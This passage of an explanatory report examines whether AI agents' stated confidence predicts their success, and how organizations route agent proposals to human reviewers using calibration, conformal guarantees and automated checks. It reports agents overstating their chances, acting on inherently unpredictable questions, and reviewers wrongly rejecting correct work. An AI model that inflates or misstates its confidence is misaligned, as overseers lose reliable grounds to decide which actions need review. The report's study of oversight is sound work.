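| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

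The errors were mostly overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Estimates made after the work had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude. If each agent had always stated its own success rate instead, the scores would have been 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively.

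Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain this. In a side test on 25 tasks, both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

For all three models, the AUROC was lower after the agent had seen the patch than before. This is odd, because the agent had strictly more information. It may also be chance. Each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks, so the figures are very imprecise:

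| | 95% interval before the work | 95% interval after the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 to 0.78 | 0.42 to 0.67 |

Each of these intervals includes the value expected from guessing. All three models' results favour the earlier estimate, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the results were independent. Because the models worked on the same tasks, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

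Kaddour and colleagues suspect that the effect, if real, occurs because a plausible patch anchors the estimate, so that the agent judges how the code looks and stops thinking about how hard the task is. In one task, involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on an exact name inside another piece of software, which it couldn't look up. After reading a tidy patch, it gave 82%, and the patch failed. A patch can look tidy even when a name in it is a guess. Programmers made a similar mistake with AI-written assertions, seldom testing the ones that looked plausible.

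After the work, the average confidence estimate rose slightly for GPT, but it fell for Claude and fell by 22 points for Gemini. Anchoring therefore works as an explanation only if patches changed which tasks received high estimates, rather than raising confidence overall.

Estimates during the work were no better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Over the same period, GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a fall gives a supervisor little reason to stop a run. Claude's even fell slightly more on the successes (46 points) than on the failures (38 points). This may be because half-finished work looks doubtful whether or not it is going well.

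As GPT's estimates fell, its expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed near 0.53. The estimates were closer to the true success rate but no better at predicting which tasks would succeed. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

### Asking for bugs

Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. When estimates are too high, any change that lowers all of them reduces this error. A change is more useful if it lowers the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones.

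GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so the search for bugs didn't help a reviewer tell them apart. Rescaling its ordinary estimates would have improved calibration far more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Both models seem to have become better at telling failed patches from successful ones, but there were too few successes for either gain to be statistically significant.

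Telling an agent to find problems can make its estimate more accurate. One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added a line so that searches would fetch an extra identifier. An agent asked for an ordinary review gave the patch an 85% chance of working. An agent told to find problems followed the data further, noticed that the code that assembles the output would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Reviewing this way cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23, which is little compared with the cost of a person's time.

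Agreement between models was a poor substitute for this kind of scrutiny. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Agreement here mostly meant that all three overestimated the chance of success, although one developer in the interviews felt safer when two agents gave the same answer. After looking for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of their shared predictions were right.

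### Newer models

Several groups have since measured later models on other kinds of work.

- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling.
- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented financial documents.
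- *AgentTime* (2026) compares the scores that coding agents gave their own programs with the results of hidden tests.
- *Blind Spots* (2026) reports predictions that models made about command-line tasks after reading only the description.

| Model | Work | Stated minus achieved, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | +51 | Khaitan and colleagues, November 2026 |
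| GPT-5.6 Sol | Document questions | +17 | Sánchez, September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Document questions | +5 | Sánchez, September 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing programs | about +20 | *AgentTime*, October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Writing programs | usually below −10 | *AgentTime*, October 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks | +13 to +15 | *Blind Spots*, October 2026 |
| Tmax-9B | Command-line tasks | +22 to +24 | *Blind Spots*, October 2026 |
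| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks | +38 to +41 | *Blind Spots*, October 2026 |

The gap is largest in the mathematical result, where the mean stated probability was 61.7% and the success rate was 10.3%. The forecasts were far off, even though settling a tenth of a list of open conjectures is a striking achievement. Letting the model pick the problems does not excuse the gap, because a calibrated forecaster who picks problems with at least an even chance of success will settle at least half of them. The effort spent on each problem varied, so more attempts might have raised the success rate. The estimates were somewhat useful for ranking problems, as the model tended to give higher probabilities to those it went on to settle.

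The two document rows cover answers that a model rated at least 90% certain when the evidence was surrounded by irrelevant files. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of 123 answers this highly, with an average certainty of 98.4%, but only 81.4% of those 118 were right. Using the stakes of the first worked example, where a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 20, executing proposals without review would appear to gain an average of 0.66 per proposal based on the stated certainty, but would lose 2.9 at the actual success rate.

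Fable 5 used more of the scale. It was right on 89% of the answers it rated at 90% or more, 65% of those it rated in the 80s, and one of the six it rated below 60%. Sorting the answers by these broad bands alone gives an AUROC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez's grading program sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their wording, so both models were probably less overconfident than measured.

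Opus 5 underrates its own work. It estimated that two of its programs would each pass 86% of the hidden tests, and they passed 99.5% and 96.7%. In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates in the mid-90s to some programs that scored below 50%. A reviewer who subtracts 20 points from every agent's estimate would make Opus 5's error worse. These figures estimate the share of tests a program will pass, not the chance that it is correct. The comparison between generations is rough because the older models gave their estimates in the same turn as the work and the newer ones gave them in a separate turn.

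In *Blind Spots*, every model predicted less success on the harder of two sets of tasks, but its actual success rate fell further, so the gap between the two grew by 2–3 points. An organization that measures an agent's overconfidence on routine work will therefore tend to underestimate how overconfident the agent is on difficult work.

### When certainty does separate right from wrong

Agents that search the web for a specific answer have done much better on discrimination. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on 646 difficult research questions, with eight attempts at each. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, with a range of 0.74 to 0.92 across combinations of model and question set.

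Halfway through, it was no higher than 0.60, and it was still below 0.70 when the agent had completed 90% of its steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's stated certainty started at 70%, fell to 55% as it tried different searches, and reached 95% once it had found the man and confirmed the details. Its early ratings applied to lines of search that it later dropped. On one question set, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction.

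The difference in tasks probably partly explains the contrast with the coding study. A page that matches every clue in a question is strong evidence for an answer, and failing to find one is a reason for doubt, whereas a patch can look finished and still fail. But the studies also used different models, and the research agents rated their own work while the coding estimates came from a second agent, so the type of task may not be the whole explanation. In experiments with four models, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken so far.

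Good ranking and poor calibration often occur together. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports agents whose confidence exceeded their success throughout but was still useful for ranking, like that of the inflated agent in the ten-case example. The suggested reason for this overconfidence is that agents tend to justify actions they have already committed to. The reverse also occurs. A correction method in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) brought estimates for coding runs by Claude Opus 4.7 much closer to the true success rate, but the corrected estimates still ranked the runs poorly.

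### Search tools and checking tools

The tools an agent uses may also affect its certainty. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024. One version answered from memory, one was instructed to use a tool, and one was trained to use it. To isolate the effect on certainty, the paper compares them only on questions that all three got wrong.

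| Questions and tool | From memory | Instructed to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (NQ), search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Factual questions (HotpotQA), search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500), code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can be mistaken for support. The model may also become more confident simply because it has searched.

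The experiment does not rule out other explanations. It tested the search tool only on factual questions and the code tool only on mathematics, so the subject could account for part of the difference. Merely instructing the model to use code also lowered its accuracy, from 63% to 49% on MATH-500. Difficulty using a tool could lower a model's stated certainty, whatever feedback the tool gives.

The main limit of this comparison is model size. It used one model with 3 billion parameters, and the largest model in the paper has 7 billion, while Li and colleagues' research agents had between 27 billion and a trillion. Even with code, the small model was at least 87% sure, on average, of answers that were all wrong. The larger agents, which also relied on search, had final certainty that separated right answers from wrong ones well. These results are compatible, since certainty can be too high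 on wrong answers and still be higher on right ones, but the pattern in the table may not hold for a current leading model.

### Certainty about the diagnosis

Most of these figures concern whether finished work succeeded. There is much less evidence on certainty about a cause. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) describes a language model that diagnoses faults in computer networks. The model stated a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 74 of 104 test cases, and across the full range its accuracy did not rise steadily with its confidence. A reviewer could not use the confidence scores to decide which of those 74 diagnoses to examine first.

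Reviewers still have to judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industrial plants, grades the understanding of a hazard separately from the choice of action. Low certainty about the diagnosis is a poor reason to refuse an action that would contain the danger whatever its exact cause.

A reviewer who gets both numbers cannot simply multiply them. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so an agent that states 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. The whole task succeeds half the time if the steps always succeed or fail together, but never if each succeeds only when the other fails. Multiplication gives 25% in both cases. It is better to ask the agent how likely the action is to be right if the diagnosis is right, and how likely if the diagnosis is wrong, then combine the answers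 as in the earlier calculation.

### The stated probability and the decision to act

An accurate probability is of limited use if the agent's decisions do not follow it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. Each of the twelve models could give a probability, search the web, or decline to answer because the outcome was unpredictable.

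On 40 such cases, the models gave an answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when the prompt also included a panel of genuine market indicators. Their stated certainty hardly changed, with the average distance between their stated probability and 50% growing from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

A separate experiment on 24 market events tested whether the panel's contents affected how often the models answered. They answered 24.5% of the time in the baseline condition without the full panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% when Aggarwal replaced every figure on the panel with one from another date. Figures from the wrong date therefore raised the answer rate about as much as the correct ones did.

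Three Claude models account for most of the effect in these averages. With the full real panel, Claude Sonnet 5's answer rate rose from 4% to 63%, Haiku 4.5's from 0% to 46%, and Opus 4.8's from 0% to 13%. Four models never answered in any condition, although one of them mostly produced output that the scoring program could not read. Three others nearly always answered, and two showed a weak effect.

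How bad these answers were is debatable. A client given a probability of 52% can see that the outcome is a toss-up, which is true. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as commitments, the rate with the full panel in the 40-case experiment is 7.5% instead of 54.0%. The gap matters more when the decision triggers an action, such as a trade or a server restart, because the action has the same effect whatever the stated probability.

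The models could identify unpredictable questions when asked to, but they did not use this ability in their ordinary decisions. When told to classify each question first, they classified 90% of the panel questions as inherently unpredictable, and they almost never answered a question they had classified this way. They could also read the panels, making one error in 859 answers to questions that could be answered from the data.

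An auditor who checked only the probabilities could easily have passed these models. Their average forecast was 49.1%, and the events happened 50.6% of the time. The ECE was 0.079 with five bins and 0.211 with ten, so the verdict would have depended on the arbitrary choice of how many bins to use. But the AUROC was 0.346, worse than guessing, which means the models tended to give higher probabilities to events that did not happen than to events that did. The models mostly agreed with one another and followed recent price movements, so this reversal may be specific to the period. To find the problem with the decisions, an auditor has to record when an agent acts and include cases where it should decline.

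*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a November study of coding agents, is an example of auditing decisions directly. It records how often ten models accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, catching 23% of the wrong work and rejecting 8% of the correct work. It was the only model whose difference between the two rates, 15 points, exceeded the 10.5-point threshold from the first worked example. GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of the wrong work but also rejected 58% of the correct work. An automated review may cost much less than that example assumed, which would lower the threshold, but GPT-6 Astra's difference of about one point is too small to distinguish from zero.

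## Can stated certainty decide which proposals a person sees?

An organization that cannot review every proposal can let an agent carry out those it states with high certainty and send the rest to a person. This is called routing, and it works only if agents tend to state lower certainty when their proposals are wrong, which many agents do not. Simple corrections bring stated certainty closer to actual success rates, but they don't change which proposals rank as least certain. Other measures predict success better but become unreliable on unfamiliar work. Some actions are harmful enough to need review however certain the agent is.

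### Where the wrong proposals fall

Take the 1,000 proposals of the first worked example, of which 900 are right. Suppose the agent rates 800 of them as near certain and these run unreviewed, while the reviewer sees the other 200 and has the same catch rate (60%) and false rejection rate (5%) as before. The outcome depends on where the 100 wrong proposals fall:

| Confident, run unreviewed | Doubtful, reviewed | AUROC | Total value |
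|---|---|---|---|
| 720 right, 80 wrong | 180 right, 20 wrong | 0.50 | −889 |
| 780 right, 20 wrong | 120 right, 80 wrong | 0.83 | −166 |
| 795 right, 5 wrong | 105 right, 95 wrong | 0.92 | +15 |

Reviewing everything gave −45, and reviewing nothing gave −1,100. In the first row, the agent is as confident in its wrong proposals as in its right ones, so routing is the same as reviewing a random fifth of the work. In the second row, the agent separates right from wrong far better than the coding agents in Kaddour's study did, but routing is still worse than reviewing everything. This is because 97.5% of the proposals it is confident in are right, and at these stakes a proposal should run unreviewed only if its chance of being right is above about 98.8%.

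Only the third row beats full review, and even there, refusing all 200 doubtful proposals without review would raise the total to 695, because barely half of them are right. The reviewer would need a catch rate of about 96% to do better. People tend to catch more faults when faults are common, but probably not enough to reach that rate.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how much work different scores could release from review. A small language model answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about a supplied passage, and got 81% right. For each score, they looked for a threshold above which the answers were accurate enough to use unreviewed:

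| Score | ECE | AUROC | Share released at 90% accuracy | Share released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Same model judging the answer in a second call | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Probability the model gave to the words of its answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

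The model's stated certainty was among the best calibrated scores, but it took only eight distinct values, and no threshold on it picked out a group of answers that was 90% right. It therefore released no answers from review. The classifier had three times the calibration error but released most answers. When its threshold was set for 95% accuracy, 43% of the answers left for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would spend more of their time on wrong answers. The model has only 2 billion parameters, and a leading model may well rate its own answers better. The classifier also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model seldom provide.

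Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 agent systems audited patient records and stated their confidence in each verdict. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% accuracy by sending doubtful cases to a clinician, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Both needed a lot of review for a gain of only about three points.

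### Correcting the numbers

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that if an agent overstates its chance of being right by a fixed amount, a threshold on its stated certainty works like one set lower by that amount. For example, if an agent overstates by 20 percentage points, a rule that releases every proposal with a stated certainty above 95% releases every proposal with a real chance above 75%.

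Platt scaling corrects this from the agent's record. Someone collects past proposals whose outcomes are known and converts each stated certainty c into log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). They then choose the two numbers a and b that make this formula fit the outcomes best:

corrected certainty = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b)))

Suppose that proposals rated 95% succeeded 70% of the time, and those rated 85% succeeded 60% of the time. The best fit is then a = 0.365 and b = −0.228, and a new proposal rated 99% gets a corrected certainty of 81%. To reach 98.8% after correction, the agent would have to state 99.9997%. The correction works as intended here, and it sends practically every proposal to the reviewer.

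Isotonic regression assumes only that success should not fall as certainty rises. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which pools neighbouring groups that are out of order. Suppose an agent has 20 past proposals at each of four levels:

| Stated certainty | Observed success | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% | 60% |
| 90% | 55% | 60% |
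| 95% | 80% | 80% |

The success rate drops from the second level to the third, so the procedure merges them and gives both their average. It repeats this until no drop remains. The method can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data than Platt scaling, and here it gives proposals rated 80% and 90% the same estimate.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both apply a monotonic function, which doesn't move a lower-rated proposal above a higher-rated one. If a wrong proposal is rated 97% and a right one 92%, correction won't put the right one first. AUROC depends only on which of two proposals ranks higher, so Platt scaling leaves it unchanged and isotonic regression changes it only through ties. The exception is an agent whose success falls as its certainty rises, for which Platt scaling can fit a negative value of a and reverse the order.

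Platt scaling cut the calibration error of Alves and Vermeersch's classifier from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing its AUROC. It also brought the calibration error of every other score they tested to 0.02 or below, but the stated certainty remained useless for routing. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), applying Platt scaling to seven models changed no AUROC by more than 0.003.

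Correction is still worth doing, because a threshold calculated from costs works only if proposals stated at 95% certainty succeed about 95% of the time. Using a separate curve for each kind of task can also improve the ranking. An agent might state 90% certainty for both configuration changes and database repairs, but succeed at 95% of the first and 60% of the second. A single curve would leave them tied, but with separate curves the database repairs would score lower and go to a person.

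Routing by uncorrected confidence can add requests for help without improving results. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) reports a test on 134 simulated household tasks, in which an agent already got help from another model whenever it began repeating itself. When the agent also got help whenever its uncorrected confidence fell below 0.15, the number of requests rose from 230 to 399, but it still completed 127 tasks.

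### Predicting success from the whole run

To change the ranking, a correction needs information that the stated certainty lacks. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take it from the record of the agent's run. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), summarizes these probabilities in 48 features of four kinds:

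- how confidence changes from one step to the next
- how much it fluctuates within a step
- its level at the first and last steps
- the overall shape of the run, such as the number of steps and their length.

A logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of success. One version uses all 48 features but keeps their weights small. The other drops the features that contribute little, and usually keeps 15 to 25. Zhang and colleagues chose a simple model because labelled runs are expensive to collect. Trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and more consistent errors than neural networks that took the raw probabilities as input.

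They tested HTC on eight benchmarks with up to 500 tasks each. Three involve factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four involve mathematics or expert reasoning (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE), and GAIA consists of longer assignments that need planning and tools. The table compares the smaller version of HTC with the agent's stated certainty and with the average token probability of the last step after temperature scaling, a correction with a single adjustable number:

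| Benchmark | Measure | Stated certainty | Last step, rescaled | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | ECE | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 |
| | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | ECE | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 |
| | AUROC | 0.593 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE | ECE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 |
| | AUROC | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

Ranking improved only moderately, and least on HLE, where the calibration error fell most. As with the computer science proofs, a low calibration error means little where the agent usually fails. Temperature scaling is also a weak baseline there, because it normally pulls high certainties towards 50%, which is still far too high. Platt scaling would have been a fairer baseline because it can lower all the certainties. The best AUROC in the table, 0.75, is below the 0.83 at which routing still did worse than full review in the worked example.

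The most informative features came mostly from the first and last steps on GPQA, but from across the whole run on SimpleQA. HTC needs token probabilities, which not every provider supplies, and it scores a run only after it ends. That suits an agent that investigates first and then proposes one action, but it is too late for an agent that changes things as it goes.

### Adding checks on the content

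A program outside the model can also do the checking. In *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026) put such a program, TrustBench, between the agent's decision and its execution. TrustBench first corrects the agent's stated confidence with isotonic regression, using a separate curve for each agent and field. It then runs checks that don't require knowing the right answer, such as whether cited sources exist, whether the information is recent and whether the action breaks a safety rule. The confidence counts for 30% of the final score and the checks for 70%. Depending on the score, the action proceeds, triggers a warning or request for confirmation, or stops.

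With these weights, an agent's confidence can add at most 0.3 to the score. If its corrected confidence is 0.9 and the checks give 0.2, the score is 0.41.

Sharma and colleagues collected harmful actions that unrestricted agents took on medical, financial and general questions, then measured how many remained under each arrangement. Corrected confidence alone reduced the number only slightly. The full system left about 10–13% of them, and each check took less than 0.2 seconds. The medical version requires evidence from approved sources such as the PubMed research database, so it can block a confident dosage recommendation that has no support.

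The experiment does not show that confidence contributes anything to the full system, because Sharma and colleagues report no result for the checks alone. They also adjusted confidence towards another language model's scores, so any faults that model overlooks would count as successes. They report that task completion stayed high, but they give no false rejection rate, which makes TrustBench hard to compare with a human reviewer.

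### Why certainty is not enough

A probability of success does not show how much a failure would cost. If review always leads to the right decision, the earlier rule for financial records reduces to the one DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use: a proposal goes to a person whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the threshold is 99.9%, and establishing a success rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Few organizations will ever have enough evidence to use certainty to decide whether a person reviews the most harmful actions.

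Agents are inconsistent when they weigh these costs themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions to make, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with a hint about how accurate each prediction was likely to be. Some models acted without asking for review once the likely accuracy reached about 54%, and others only above 90%. When an error cost four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini made the better choice 64.7% of the time. Telling it the cost and letting it reason for longer raised this to 87.1%. A smaller model trained to do the calculation was almost always right when it had the hint, and right about 84% of the time without it. Teaching a model the calculation is therefore easier than getting it to estimate the probability.

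Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a medical safety system that assesses risk separately from confidence. Language models play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist in up to three tiers. Each one rates a case's risk from low to critical, gives its confidence in that rating, and recommends whether to pass the case up. The system can also request a human. The last agent's confidence was typically higher when the system requested a human than when it did not, and most of the cases with confidence above 0.90 had a high or critical risk rating. A rule that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have missed many of them.

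Kim and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive, but the agents' confidence is in the risk rating, and being 95% sure that a case is critical is a good reason to call a doctor. The instructions also told the agents to pass on high-risk cases. The result therefore shows that the system followed a sensible rule, but it provides little evidence about whether agents can recognize danger unprompted.

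In Kim and colleagues' clinician study, six doctors each worked through 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decision first, then saw a flowchart of the system's reasoning with its recommendation, and rated it. The system alone was right on 8 of the 20 scenarios, and on 12 after the researchers added the doctors' feedback. The doctors' own decisions were right 51.8% of the time on average. Feedback corrected 4 of the system's 12 errors, a catch rate of 33%, and made none of its 8 right answers wrong. Four corrections are too few to rule out chance. The standard for a right answer is also debatable, since the triage benchmark used elsewhere in the paper scores answers by whether they match a given ethical outlook, such as fairness.

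The doctors agreed moderately on whether human oversight had been necessary (an intraclass correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), little on whether the recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how well the system had handled the safety risks (−0.10). The decision on a case routed to an expert may therefore depend on which expert reviews it.

Risk also varies within a category of action. A rule that sends every file operation to a person treats writing to a scratch file like deleting a home directory. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to sort individual actions into three groups: execute, ask a person, and refuse. Adjusting a threshold shifts actions between executing and asking, but cannot turn a refusal into either. They report two error rates, the share of harmless actions that interrupt a person and the share of actions needing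 a person that run anyway. DeepSeek-V3, used as the sorter, would have looked good on interruptions alone, since it interrupted a person for only 3.7% of the harmless actions, but it let through more than 57% of the actions that needed a person.

Certainty and risk together still don't show whether the reviewer can judge a case better than the agent. Lin and colleagues describe learning to defer, in which a case goes to an expert only if the expert's expected loss, plus a penalty for asking, is lower than the machine's. An obscure fault may leave the agent 60% sure and the available reviewer no better able to diagnose it. Sending the case to that reviewer would add work and delay, so it would be better to gather more evidence, find another reviewer or refuse.

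### Unfamiliar cases

Every correction so far relies on past cases resembling new ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting HTC on one benchmark and applying it to another:

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if fitted on the target | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
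| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Moving between two sets of factual questions did no harm. From MMLU-Pro to HLE, the ranking stayed intact, but the probabilities were off by 50 points on average. A threshold carried over from MMLU-Pro would be badly wrong there, but outcomes from the new tasks would be enough to reset it. From SimpleQA to GPQA, the ranking also got worse, which rescaling cannot fix. In *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents another method of estimating certainty, about 100 labelled examples from an unfamiliar field also cut the calibration error, from 0.271 to 0.050, but did not restore the lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

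Training on a mixture of tasks helps somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues fitted HTC on the other seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA, its calibration error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 when they fitted it on GAIA itself. But its AUROC was also lower, at 0.647 compared with 0.686.

Routing can be much less reliable on new sets of questions. Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier to six such sets, on which the model was right 65% of the time. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%, so errors more than doubled without any visible sign. Even with a new threshold chosen on the new answers, the share it could release at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. Using TrustBench's checks outside their intended field also raised the rate of harm by 25–35%.

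### What a guarantee covers

Selective prediction systems answer some cases and abstain on others. Answering fewer cases usually lowers the error rate among them. A graph of error rate against the share of cases answered shows what each confidence threshold would have achieved on past cases, but it doesn't guarantee the same results on new ones. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee for new cases, under stated assumptions.

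KnowNo, a planner for robots described in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), shows how it works. A language model lists possible next actions and scores each one. Suppose the user wants the right action to be on the robot's shortlist at least 90% of the time, and has 99 example instructions whose right action is known. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each example, record the score that the model gave to the right action.
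2. Sort the 99 scores and take the tenth lowest, say 0.15, as the threshold.
3. For a new instruction, shortlist every action that scores at least 0.15.

If only one action is left on the shortlist, the robot performs it. If more than one is left, the robot asks a person. For example, it asks when scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05 leave two actions. This works even if the model's scores are not calibrated, because poor scores only produce longer shortlists and more questions.

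The guarantee is that the right action will be on the shortlist in at least 90% of cases overall, not that 90% of the actions performed without asking are right. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, 400 shortlists have a single action, so the robot acts without asking, and 100 shortlists lack the right action. If all 100 are among the 400, the robot is right only 75% of the time when it acts alone, and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee extends to the finished task only if the person always picks the right action when it is on the list. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) notes that the average may also hide a subgroup with much poorer coverage.

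The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case is like another random draw from the pool that supplied the examples. A new type of fault or an update to the model breaks this assumption. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds that letting a model read other agents' answers also breaks it. A model calibrated while answering alone then loses its guarantee, even on the same questions, because the other answers change its scores.

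Low error rates are also hard to guarantee for rare faults and long runs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies conformal methods to blocking forbidden actions, and finds that with n labelled violations, the method cannot certify a miss rate below about 1/(n + 1) unless it blocks everything. Certifying 1% takes about 99 known violations, which a careful organization may not have. Lin and colleagues point out that the error bounds for single steps add up. If each step has at most a 1% chance of error, the only general bound on the chance of any error in a 20-step run is 20%.

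An organization can check whether its assumptions still hold by having people review a random sample of the confident proposals, as Alves and Vermeersch recommend. Otherwise, nobody looks at the proposals released without review until one causes visible damage. To confirm the 98.8% success rate that the worked example requires, reviewers would need to check about 250 sampled proposals in a row, each closely enough to expose a silent fault, and find them all correct.

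## What should the reviewer be shown?

What reviewers see on the screen affects whether they notice a fault in a proposal. A summary of the agent's work can make review faster and more comfortable, but in the experiment closest to this kind of review, it did not help people catch more wrong answers. Confidence ratings that come partly from other models have had better results, as have displays that make people think before they see the advice.

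### What each item can reveal

Suppose that a shop's website keeps failing. An agent concludes that the server's disk is full and proposes deleting old log files. Each item on the reviewer's screen could expose a different error:

| What the reviewer sees | An error it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The exact command and its target | The command would also delete a folder of invoices |
| The expected effects | The deletion is permanent, or would free too little space |
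| The evidence, with its source and time | The disk reading comes from a different server |
| The assumptions | The agent assumed that nobody needs the logs, but an auditor does |
| The alternatives | Moving the files would also work, and could be undone |
| The trace, or record of the agent's steps | The agent never checked whether the server had run out of memory |
| The stated certainty | The agent rates this diagnosis much lower than its usual ones |

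The reviewer must see the exact command that will run, because a paraphrase such as "clean up old logs" would hide that it deletes invoices. Evidence can also mislead a reviewer who doesn't ask what it proves. A disk usage reading of 100% shows that the disk is full, but not that this is why the website fails. Dissanayake and colleagues watched people run tests that could not have exposed the fault, and concluded that reviewers need help recognizing when the evidence they have can't support their conclusion. The agent's stated certainty is the least specific item, since it can indicate that a proposal needs closer review but not which part.

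### Reading a long trace

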